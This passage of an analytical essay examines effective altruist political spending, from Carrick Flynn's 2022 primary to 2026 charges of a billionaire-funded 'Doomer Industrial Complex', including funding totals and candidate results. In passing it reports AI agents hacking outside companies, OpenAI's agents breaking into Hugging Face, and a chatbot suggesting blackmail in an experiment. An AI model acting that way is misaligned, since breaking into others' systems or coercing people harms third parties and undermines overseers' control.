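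After the primary, Aaron Gertler, who had donated to Flynn, argued in a comment on Daniel Eth's essay that readers would have welcomed a well-written case against donating. He suspected that nobody had the time, arguments and motive to write one. One person then told him they had held back comments partly to avoid angering people and causing drama, and Gertler said he now took that explanation more seriously.

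Michael Chen later described donating the maximum for the primary and making calls for the campaign, while privately noticing that most news coverage was negative, comments on Oregon's Reddit forums were mostly hostile, and few people outside the movement were donating or volunteering. Chen kept quiet mainly out of fear that the press would report the criticism and hurt Flynn. In hindsight, Chen saw that this was no reason to avoid discussing the negative news stories, since reporters had written them.

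These accounts support Habryka's conclusion better than his explanation. There is little evidence that leaders punished critics, and one supporter of Flynn said the only effective altruist who had been rude to them was an opponent of the donations. But people did hold back criticism, so potential donors heard less of it. Supporters of any candidate do this because their opponents also read what they write, but it does more damage in a movement whose members decide where to give by reading one another's arguments. Snyder-Beattie's readers needed to estimate Flynn's chances of winning, and Chen's observations were good reasons to lower that estimate.

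*A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*, a late 2025 essay by one of Habryka's colleagues, suggests ways to prevent a repeat. The author had donated to Flynn but felt "kinda skeezy about it", because the argument for supporting him seemed to be that he was an effective altruist. The author felt more confident giving $7,000 to Bores, because Bores had got the RAISE Act through the legislature.

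The essay warns that political allies tend to praise one another and keep quiet about one another's faults. It proposes that some people investigate candidates while others raise money for them. The investigators would work as individuals, so none would have to protect an organization's reputation, and would publish their findings after the fundraising. Prediction markets could estimate how likely a politician is to keep particular promises. The author admits that powerful people might retaliate or sue. Reviews published that late can't stop a bad donation, but they would help donors decide whose advice to trust in the next race.

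## The charge that a billionaire-funded network manufactures fear of AI

In October 2023, seventeen months after Flynn's defeat, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about salaries and research grants, not election ads. Opponents of AI regulation used it to claim that concern about AI risk is the product of a coordinated network funded by a few effective altruist billionaires. This charge is broader than the attacks Flynn's rivals had made on his backer. It threatens the whole cause, because anyone who believes it has a reason to dismiss every expert, reporter and voter who worries about AI.

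### From Senate fellows to a "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to get a license before working on advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

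The critics in the article mostly worried about harm AI was already doing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown, feared that warnings about extinction would distract Congress from biased systems, misinformation and lost privacy. They also thought licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. In a second Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an anonymous biosecurity researcher called the arrival of effective altruists in Washington "an epic infiltration", and another critic called the movement a cult.

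Conservatives drew a different lesson from the same facts. The Daily Caller News Foundation retold the first article as a story about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organization. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received money from Open Philanthropy and helped draft President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Cruz argued that the order would let the government control what Americans see and share. He suspected the network of helping the government use misinformation as an excuse for censorship, whereas Raji had complained that it cared too little about misinformation.

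That month, California was deciding on its own AI law, SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt explains that she had started looking into who paid for AI warnings because she was frustrated with what she called "mass hysteria" in the news. Her review of the year, Techdirt's *2024*, linked the bill to AI safety advocates and described their movement as "top-down" and dependent on a few effective altruist billionaires.

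David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took up Weiss-Blatt's research in November 2025. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned Americans against AI with "propaganda money". He compared polls in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The figure that made headlines, more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk from AI, came from Weiss-Blatt.

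Conservative outlets investigated parts of the network. The Washington Examiner wrote about the Horizon fellows on November 6, 2025, and about a fellowship for journalists eight days later. The Dossier complained in *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* that readers of an article in Bloomberg or The Guardian cannot tell that it exists because a Democratic donor's foundation paid for it. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, published a report in 2026 on what it called a "$43 billion machine" with Anthropic at its center. The group's president, Aiden Buzzetti, summarized the report in *The $43 Billion Machine* and asked for a federal law to override state AI rules.

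The accusation also spread to people with no apparent connection to effective altruism. The Daily Wire's *Left-wing foreign billionaires fund groups trying to cripple AI infrastructure* covered a report on more than $39 million in foreign money for groups that oppose data centers. The main recipients were environmental and progressive organizations such as the Sierra Club and Indivisible.

### The administration's campaign of September 2026

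In mid-September 2026, after AI agents had hacked outside companies, several AI industry leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, called for slower development. On September 14, Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax.

By the next day, the Pentagon had posted its slogan against effective altruism, and Emil Michael, an under secretary there, had attacked the movement on Fox News, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Sacks, by then a former AI czar, repeated the charge of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the posts as part of a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Forlini reports that Defense Secretary Pete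 Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. The Pentagon was then in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions.

A memo that circulated in the White House the following week connected the two targets. Its author, an outside political adviser to Trump, wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare. The memo named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the people who built the network. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy opponent because of his politics and his focus on AI safety.

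Dario Amodei did not found effective altruism and has told interviewers that he is not a member. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said she does not identify with the term. But as a student, Dario took the movement's pledge to give away 10 percent of his income, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026). Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy who was once Dario's roommate. The memo exaggerated Dario's role, but he and his company have much closer ties to the movement than their public statements suggest.

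The movement had critics on the left as well as among Trump's allies, who accused effective altruists of holding the AI industry back. In October 2026, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argued in The New Republic that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it gave them a moral excuse for hoarding wealth.

### The best case for the charge

The charge is most convincing when it does not depend on a conspiracy. Suppose a senator wants to know whether AI could kill large numbers of people. The fellow in the senator's office, the think tank whose expert testifies and the nonprofit that organized a public statement by scientists all say the danger is serious. One foundation funded all of them, though they look like independent sources, as the three super PACs behind Flynn did in Oregon. Each may be sincere, because the foundation chose to fund people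 who already shared its concern, but nobody funded an equal number who did not.

Robin Hanson, the economist whose tug-of-war comparison effective altruists had used to argue against running candidates, told Politico that the money was "overwhelmingly lopsided" and that technologists who disagreed had no funding or organizations to make their case. Two of the biosecurity researchers who criticized the movement asked for anonymity because groups linked to it funded their employers. If people who depend on the money keep their doubts private, politicians will overestimate how much experts agree.

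The charge combines four separate claims: that a few donors supply most of the money, that the recipients coordinate with each other, that public concern is manufactured, and that the aim is regulation that favors Anthropic. People often cite evidence for one as if it proved the others.

### How concentrated the money is

Moore, who works at Giving What We Can, estimates that organizations in the effective giving movement directed about $2 billion to charity in 2025. About 30 percent, or $600 million, went toward reducing global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI and pandemics. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, directed about $1 billion in total and spent about half of it on those risks. By these rough figures, it supplied about five-sixths of the movement's funding for reducing them.

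Moore's survey leaves out several funders, so the true share is probably somewhat lower. Coefficient has also begun raising money from other donors, though Moskovitz and Tuna remain its main source. Still, a critic who says one couple pays for most of this work is close to right.

The grants went to many of the institutions that officials ask for advice. Politico reported most of the sums below, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported the $36 million for Redwood.

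| Recipient | What it does | Grants from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | Think tank on technology and security | $97 million, 2019–2021 |
| Redwood Research | AI safety research | $36 million, 2025 |
| OpenAI | AI company | $30 million, 2017 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Academic research | $16.5 million, 2016–2023 |
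| RAND | Think tank | $15.5 million, 2023, mostly for biosecurity |
| Center for AI Safety | Organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk | $5.2 million, 2022 |
| Horizon Institute | Places fellows in government | Nearly $3 million, 2022 |

CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy in those years. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI asked two outside organizations, including Redwood, to analyze the breach. Its request shows that few independent groups can do such work, and that many of them would shrink if one foundation cut its funding.

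Some critics have described these grants inaccurately. Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. He also said $16 million in grants to RAND was for work on AI risk, although Politico had reported that about $10 million of it was for biosecurity.

### Where the billion-dollar totals come from

Weiss-Blatt explained her $1 billion figure in a post on X, preserved in a collection of bookmarks called *Test Information Space*. She started with two existing summaries of spending on AI risk, which gave totals of $500 million and $883 million. Neither included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Adding it brought the totals to about $1.2 billion and $1.5 billion, which she rounded to "over $1 billion".

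Most of the institute's $665 million came from one unexpectedly large donation. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who helped create the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a large quantity of Shiba Inu tokens, a joke currency. He expected the institute to get $10 million to $25 million for them, but it got about $500 million, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026). So if Weiss-Blatt started from the lower summary, more than half of her total is money that one organization received rather than money it has spent.

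The figure is a reasonable estimate of how much donors had committed to AI risk over the years. It does not support Sacks's claim about propaganda, because it includes technical research, university centers and money not yet spent. Open Philanthropy alone had put $336 million into AI safety research, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025).

An essay that Pirate Wires (2026) republished from the magazine Compact gives a second total. It says that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism spent $1.25 billion in 2025, but doesn't name them. According to Moore's figures, Coefficient and GiveWell together directed about $1.49 billion that year, so the six cannot include both unless the totals were calculated differently. The essay also doesn't say that the money was for AI, and most of it probably was not, because Moore's estimate for AI, pandemics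 and all other catastrophic risks combined is less than half of $1.25 billion.

Totals like these vary because there is no complete list of grants and no agreed definition of an effective altruist funder. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* thought Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, so some estimates could be too low.

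The Bull Moose total is the least informative. Of its $43.7 billion, $37.8 billion is money donors have promised but not yet given, much of it from Anthropic's founders, who have pledged 80 percent of their wealth. The $5.9 billion already spent appears to include all $3.9 billion of Coefficient's grants, and in 2025 about 35 percent of Coefficient's money went to global health.

Buzzetti, who counts Bankman-Fried among the network's donors, also writes that 99.8 percent of its $611 million in political donations went to Democrats. The remaining 0.2 percent is about $1.2 million, so the report must have left out the gifts of Ryan Salame, one of Bankman-Fried's straw donors, who gave at least $23.7 million, almost all of it to support Republicans.

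### Shared money, shared people, different demands

The best evidence that the recipients work together comes from April 2023, when RAND received a $5.5 million grant for research on AI risk. That month, Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI developers to several people at the Omidyar Network, another billionaire's philanthropic group. Alstott said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff members of both parties, and he asked the people he emailed to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he wanted it private because it wasn't finished.

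That fall Alstott testified to the Senate, and Biden signed the executive order. Cruz found that the order included all six recommendations from a RAND official's testimony. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had been CSET's first director and now sat on Horizon's board and on the trust that oversees Anthropic. A small group of people who knew one another had therefore helped write a major federal policy with the same foundation's support.

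Critics infer from this that the foundation was directing them, but grant records cannot show that. RAND and CSET said that funders had no control over their conclusions. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or choose which offices they joined. A 2022 document slightly weakens Horizon's denial. In it, Open Philanthropy said the program would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests" in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

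Funders can also influence researchers without telling them what to do. Nancy Connell, who had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Politico that superiors pressed researchers to present biological threats as catastrophic to win Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large-scale threats began before its first Open Philanthropy grant and that it did not study existential risks.

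Outside funding of government staff is an old practice in Washington. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how an initiative of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google with large investments in AI, indirectly paid the salary of a White House science official. This makes the Horizon program less unusual, though Winters was criticizing Schmidt for it. Some cases are also weaker than they look. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* found that Georgetown kept paying a CSET researcher, Ben Buchanan, while he worked for the government, but that the government reimbursed the university each month.

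People in the supposed network also disagree about what the government should do. RAND's experts recommended licensing, but Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Some activists want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, which would also stop Anthropic. One commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a post about the first Politico article, cited the activist Holly Elmore's complaint that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence with AI companies.

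The record supports a weaker version of the claim. The recipients share a funder, hire from the same circle and sometimes lobby for the same policy. But nobody has produced a document in which a donor tells them what to say, and they have worked against one another on licensing and a pause.

### Whether donors created public concern

Until recently, the donors spent little on persuading the public. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that for about a decade they spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to convince universities, AI companies and government. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, an official at Open Philanthropy, credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years" and not to "splashy public communications". People may object to a campaign to influence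 a few thousand officials, but it is a poor explanation for American public opinion.

The public campaign is real, though. By spring 2026 the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had drawn just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel's videos since the start of 2025, while one video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. Drew Spartz, a YouTuber, said that a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail failed at first, then reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder".

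The danger that such campaigns emphasize is not the one that worries people most, although it should be if the campaigns created the public's fears. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. This is strong evidence because the foundation would have preferred the opposite result. Weiss-Blatt also wrote in her newsletter, which Reletter's *AI PANIC* excerpts, that years of warnings about extinction had "failed to resonate" with the public. It is hard to see how those warnings could have turned the country against AI.

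Polls on AI give different impressions depending on the question. In Politico's poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, while in a 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good. People can take extinction seriously when a pollster brings it up and still worry more about their jobs. Answers to Quinnipiac's broader question also reflect concerns about cheating, deepfakes and electricity bills, which effective altruism did little to cause.

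Events are a simpler explanation for the 63 percent. AI agents had broken into outside companies that summer, and the heads of the largest AI developers were calling for a slowdown. A worried voter could have got the idea from Altman, whose company's president was funding the super PAC that opposed strict regulation. Forlini writes that hostility to AI seemed to grow even after the administration began telling people the danger was a hoax.

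Sacks's comparison with China doesn't isolate the effect of donors, because the two countries also differ in their economies, press freedom and government messages about AI. A useful study would compare similar places or people who saw different amounts of advocacy. Nobody seems to have done one, so it is impossible to say how much the videos contributed. Direct experience doesn't fully explain the fear either, because many people who fear losing their jobs to AI have only read about it happening.

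The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a more careful version of the claim in *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*. Ng said he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, but objected to organizations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. Advocates who test messages this way may campaign on jobs or children because those subjects persuade people, even though their real concern is extinction. That would be manipulative, but it would exploit worries people already have.

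### What Anthropic stands to gain

Sacks accused Anthropic of "sophisticated regulatory capture", which means getting the government to write rules that help a company against its competitors. Safety rules can have this effect because some of the costs are the same for companies of any size. If an annual audit cost $20 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on the audit, while a newcomer with $100 million would spend 20 percent and might give up.

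Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden only companies with vast resources and would give smaller ones an advantage. Either argument can be right, depending on the law. Licensing everyone who works on advanced AI could keep newcomers out. A law like the RAISE Act, which covers only the developers of the largest models, places no burden on a small company until it becomes a big one. Such a law could still help Anthropic if its rivals had to change more than Anthropic did.

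Anthropic says good policy requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself, and it gave money to Public First Action in support of that position. Voters have good reason to be wary of a company that pays to influence the regulation of its own industry. But some of Anthropic's choices are hard to explain as profit-seeking. Clark spoke out against licensing, the policy that would most clearly have protected the company. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon led Hegseth to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

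The donors have a conflict of interest too. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee who funds AI safety work, invested early in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns into philanthropy, so he wouldn't profit personally, but his foundation would still have more to spend if the company does well. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

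This conflict gives advocates a motive to go easy on AI companies, which is almost the opposite of what Sacks alleges. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who campaigns on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates were not trying to help the companies. But he saw a "real risk" that many had become too close to the companies to propose rules that would hurt them. Anthropic might well benefit from some of the regulation that safety groups support, but the evidence that the groups intend this is weak, since most of them were worried about AI before Anthropic existed.

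### The advocates' answers

Many advocates accept that the money is concentrated but deny that this matters to the argument. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that AI developers themselves put the chance of extinction at a few percent, and that some rich people agreeing with them "isn't an argument against it". He also said that most people's fears about AI were not the ones the billionaires talk about.

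Adelstein is right that a donor's identity cannot make a claim about AI true or false. But few senators can check the technical arguments themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust, and who pays the expert and who could not afford to come are relevant to that decision. Berger took this more seriously in his reply to Politico. He acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement" and said that people should weigh the arguments instead of dismissing them. He also recalled that critics had called his foundation's work on pandemics speculative until COVID arrived.

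Others defend the movement by citing its record. Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped launch it, notes that donors have directed $1.4 billion through GiveWell to charities that should save over 340,000 lives. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, adds that most people who know effective altruism's principles support it. This offers limited reassurance to a political campaign, because most voters will first hear of those principles from an opponent.

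Advocates also reply that their critics have billionaire backers. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* examined a New York Post article that used the Bull Moose report to attack "doomers". The Post quoted the head of Build American AI without explaining who was behind the group, which belongs to Leading the Future. Leading the Future's donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Joe Lonsdale, a cofounder of the defense contractor Palantir. The Bull Moose Project shares an address with the Conservative Partnership Institute and has financial ties to it. Trump gave the institute $1 million.

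Build American AI uses methods similar to those the network's critics condemn. It launched a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy, and a marketing agency working for it offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The Future of Life Institute's planned spending of $100,000 a month amounts to $1.2 million a year. The budgets cover different activities and periods, but they make it hard to argue that AI's critics are winning public opinion by outspending its defenders.

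None of this answers the complaint about think tanks and congressional staff, where Hanson saw no comparable money on the other side in 2023. But it does weaken the charge as a reason to favor the industry's position, because a voter who distrusts any view that billionaires pay to promote would have to distrust that position too.

### Did the attacks follow campaigns or regulation?

*EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* predicted in 2022 that running candidates would create organized opposition to effective altruism. That opposition did appear, but its timing mostly suggests another cause.

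| Attack | AI policy at the time | The movement's latest election campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Politico's first article, October 2023 | Senators were drafting AI bills, including a licensing plan | Protect Our Future's spending in 2022 |
| Cruz's letter to RAND, September 2024 | Biden's order was in force and SB 1047 awaited the governor's decision | Protect Our Future's spending in 2022 |
| Sacks's post, November 2025 | New York's RAISE Act awaited the governor's signature | Bores had entered his race three weeks earlier |
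| The administration's campaign, September 2026 | AI leaders had called for a slowdown days before | Bores had lost in June and the midterms were seven weeks away |

The first two attacks came more than a year after the Flynn campaign, when the government was considering rules for AI. They were about fellowships, grants and a draft executive order. Academics, reporters and a senator made them, whereas the forecast had been that opposition would start with rival candidates.

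The later attacks are harder to classify because regulation and elections had become part of the same fight. Leading the Future was already spending against supporters of regulation, and opponents used the network charge against Bores in Manhattan. Curi and Caputo describe the attacks on Amodei as a response to his safety warnings "amid the midterm elections". But the September campaign began within days of the calls for a slowdown, and neither Trump's remarks nor the Pentagon's slogan mentioned a candidate.

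Campaign spending made the attacks more damaging. The Bull Moose report cited donations to Democrats to present AI safety as a partisan project, and the White House memo included a deliberate mention of Bankman-Fried. By 2026 several investigators were looking for damaging material about effective altruism, and they could find plenty in public records of political donations.

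## Whether voters punish candidates for who pays

Attacks on a donor hurt a candidate only if voters, or the people voters listen to, care who is paying. Flynn's defeat does not prove that they do. He had far more outside money than his rivals and lost by two to one, but he was also a newcomer with few connections in the district, and such candidates often lose regardless of who pays for their ads.

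Money can carry a stigma and still help a candidate overall, so whether it hurt Flynn depends on what his result is compared with. He might have won more votes if someone uncontroversial had paid for the same ads, and the difference would measure the stigma of Bankman-Fried's money. But he might have won fewer without the ads, because most voters would never have heard of him.

### Explanations of Flynn's defeat

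Within hours of the polls closing, Daniel Eth blamed the loss mainly on Flynn's inexperience. Flynn had no record in office, little practice at talking like a politician and few recent ties to Oregon, so he missed out on endorsements and favorable coverage. As far as Eth could tell, none of Flynn's rivals had grown up in the state either, but voters didn't treat them as outsiders because they had become involved in local life. Eth thought Flynn would probably have won if he had held local office first.

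Eth also thought the crypto connection had hurt Flynn more than expected, while his ties to effective altruism had made no difference. In Eth's account, Flynn's inexperience made the crypto problem worse, because voters who had no record to judge him by were more likely to believe that he served his backer.

Some readers of Eth's essay put more weight on the money itself. Joseph Richardson pointed out that well-funded campaigns rarely depend on one donor, and that the record spending drew national reporters and perhaps groups willing to help Salinas. Teddy Schleifer, a journalist at Puck, thought the donations had partly backfired and wondered how Flynn would have done with only $2 million. Nathan Young doubted that the donations had hurt Flynn overall, because nobody would have known who he was without Bankman-Fried.

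Klee, a business owner sympathetic to effective altruism, thought Flynn had the wrong message because voters didn't care about preventing pandemics. If they did, Klee argued, other politicians would already be talking about it. Salinas campaigned on health care, the minimum wage, abortion rights and gun control. Klee's criticism of Flynn's own campaign is fair, but most of the ads voters saw came from Protect Our Future, which presented him as a friend to seniors and a creator of jobs.

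Eth's claim that effective altruism didn't hurt Flynn is weaker than it sounds, because Flynn's rivals hardly mentioned the movement. Crypto was the easier target, and Charles He suggested that the attention to it may have left no room for attacks on effective altruism.

Flynn lost the nomination by 13,049 votes in the certified count. If everyone put off by the money voted for Salinas instead, the stigma would have had to drive away 6,525 people to cost him the nomination, or a third of those who would otherwise have chosen him. If they scattered among the other candidates in proportion to the votes each received, it would have had to drive away about 9,000, or two-fifths. That is a lot to attribute to one fact about a candidate. A weaker stigma would have increased his margin of defeat but not changed the result.

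There is some evidence that voters had turned against Flynn. In the early May poll, 26 percent had an unfavorable opinion of him and only 14 percent supported him. Voters tend to have no opinion of an obscure candidate, so these voters had probably heard something they disliked. That could have been the source of the money, his remark about the spotted owl or his voting record.

Voters may also have turned against Flynn because of the number of ads. One person quoted under Eth's essay had decided against him after getting his flyers several times a week for months, which would have been just as annoying whoever had paid for them. Another called the ads "Way too obvious of an attempt to buy a seat", which is closer to a complaint about the donor. Salinas combined the charges, calling Flynn a "phantom candidate who is being propped up by an out-of-state billionaire", according to The Hill's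 *Mystery PAC backed by crypto billionaire wants to stop next COVID*. Voters who heard that line could have rejected Flynn for either reason.

Crypto money did not put off all voters. Flynn, Reynolds and West were all backed by it, and together they won 37.6 percent of the vote, slightly more than Salinas.

### How Protect Our Future's other candidates did

Eth argued that other candidates had survived the same attack. In Georgia, Lucy McBath won even though, according to The Hill, a spokesperson for Carolyn Bourdeaux had said that a crypto billionaire with a company in the Bahamas was "bankrolling" McBath and must want something in return.

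The table lists everyone on whom the PAC spent about $500,000 or more. The amounts come from adding up the purchases that ProPublica lists.

| Candidate | District | Spending in support | Highest office held | Primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrick Flynn | Oregon 6th | $10.45 million | None | Lost |
| Lucy McBath | Georgia 7th | $1.92 million | Member of Congress | Won |
| Jasmine Crockett | Texas 30th | $1.45 million | State representative | Won |
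| Adam Hollier | Michigan 13th | $1.06 million | State senator | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee | North Carolina 4th | $1.04 million | State senator | Won |
| Shontel Brown | Ohio 11th | $1.01 million | Member of Congress | Won |
| Robert Garcia | California 42nd | $1.00 million | Mayor | Won |
| Morgan McGarvey | Kentucky 3rd | $0.97 million | State senator | Won |
| Maxwell Frost | Florida 10th | $0.96 million | None | Won |
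| Josh Lafazan | New York 3rd | $0.71 million | County legislator | Lost |
| Francis Conole | New York 22nd | $0.51 million | None | Won |
| Sydney Kamlager | California 37th | $0.50 million | State senator | Won |
| Jonathan Jackson | Illinois 1st | $0.50 million | None | Won |

Ten of the 13 won their primaries, though Conole lost in November, according to NBC News (2022). Fox Business' *Here are the Dems who benefited from the left-wing PAC* names Hollier and Lafazan as the other two who lost their primaries. Bankman-Fried's support clearly did not in itself make candidates lose.

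Inexperience didn't prevent candidates from winning either. Seven of the nine candidates who had held office won, as did three of the four who hadn't. But at least two of those three were already known. Frost was an anti-gun-violence advocate with ties to survivors of the Parkland school shooting, according to ZNetwork, and Jackson is a son of the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson. These cases suggest being known and trusted matters more than having held office.

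Comparing these races cannot separate the effect of the donor from the effect of the amount, because Flynn received more than five times as much as McBath. Eth doubted that this mattered, arguing that people react to $10 million much as they do to $2 million. The commenter utilistrutil replied that the national press may start to notice above a certain amount, and that only Flynn was likely to have received that much.

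His dependence on one donor was unusual too. Protect Our Future paid, directly or through Justice Unites Us, for about 85 percent of what super PACs and his campaign spent to elect him, compared with about a quarter for Foushee.

The PAC also chose its candidates. It told FactCheck.org, for the profile *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022), that it spent money where it thought this would improve its candidates' chances. If it mostly picked people strong enough to withstand an attack on their donor, we can learn little from their success about how such an attack would affect a weaker candidate. The table also lists a candidate as a winner even if backlash against the donor cut their margin from 20 points to 10.

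So the results of these 13 races can rule out only a stigma strong enough to defeat well-known local candidates who receive about $1 million. The results are consistent with a penalty of several points for every candidate, or with no penalty.

### Valerie Foushee's two races

Foushee's races allow a closer comparison because she defeated the same opponent, Durham County commissioner Nida Allam, in North Carolina's 4th District in both 2022 and 2026. Protect Our Future supported Foushee in 2022, and the Public First network supported her in 2026.

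In 2022 Allam complained of "a billionaire who lives in the Bahamas", and another of Foushee's rivals, the singer Clay Aiken, said the outside groups had no interests in Durham. Protect Our Future made this criticism easier. According to The Assembly, a North Carolina news site, the PAC declined to explain how it had chosen Foushee from a field that included a virologist and an expert on climate and health. Its ads did not mention pandemics.

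AIPAC's money caused more trouble among local Democrats. Its super PAC spent $2.1 million on Foushee, and the group collected another $433,000 for her campaign. Of the 399 donations it had gathered by the end of April, only seven came from people who could vote for her. The state party's Progressive Caucus withdrew its endorsement, and a state legislator who had endorsed Foushee told The Assembly she was reconsidering.

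Foushee still won by nine points with 46 percent of the vote, according to Truthout. The political scientist David McLennan told INDY Week (2022) that the attacks on PAC money "didn't get traction". Local reporters did cover the attacks, contrary to Eth's impression that this had happened only in Oregon, and INDY Week called the spending a central issue in the race. But voters already knew Foushee, who had spent 25 years in office and was supported by more than two dozen local officials.

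The second race was much closer. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic super PAC in the Public First network, spent roughly $1.6 million on Foushee, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The PAC said on its website that it supported "Democrats who put people before Big Tech", but Allam pointed to Anthropic's money and presented the PAC as Big Tech.

Allam could tie the money to a local issue. Hundreds of residents fighting a proposed data center near the town of Apex signed an open letter asking the candidates to refuse super PAC money from the AI industry (Dayen, 2026). Allam pledged to refuse it, according to Nida for Congress' *NIDA ALLAM RALLIES WITH APEX ORGANIZERS TO SAY NO TO ‘AI TAX’*. In her closing ad, she linked Foushee's backers to the American strikes on Iran, in which the military had reportedly used Claude.

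Foushee won by about one percentage point, or just over 1,000 votes, according to The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026). NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left* reports that Allam declared, "The AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress." Allam treated the money as an industry lobby's, although Public First backs candidates who favor AI regulation and Foushee promised to regulate AI in her victory statement. Like Flynn's rivals, Allam attacked the donor's business rather than effective altruism.

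Several changes besides AI money could have contributed to the fall in Foushee's margin from nine points in 2022 to one in 2026. Allam ran against Foushee and six others in 2022, but in 2026 the only other candidate had raised no money. The state had also redrawn the district. An anti-AIPAC super PAC spent nearly $1 million supporting Allam in 2026, and the United States attacked Iran on the last weekend before the vote.

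The timing of votes is weak evidence that attacks on the AI-funded ads hurt Foushee. She did far better among early and mail voters than among those who voted in person in Wake County, where the data center was planned. The ads began about ten days before election day, so attacks on them would have reached late voters most. But the war would also have influenced late voters most, and early voters tend to be older and more attached to familiar politicians.

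Dayen reports that Public Policy Polling surveyed the district in February about both the race and AI. The results may be better evidence, but nobody had released them. Without such data, it is unclear whether the ads helped or hurt Foushee overall. She won by 1,000 votes, so the ads could have saved her seat, or anger over who paid for them could have nearly made her lose it.

### Experiments on donor disclosure

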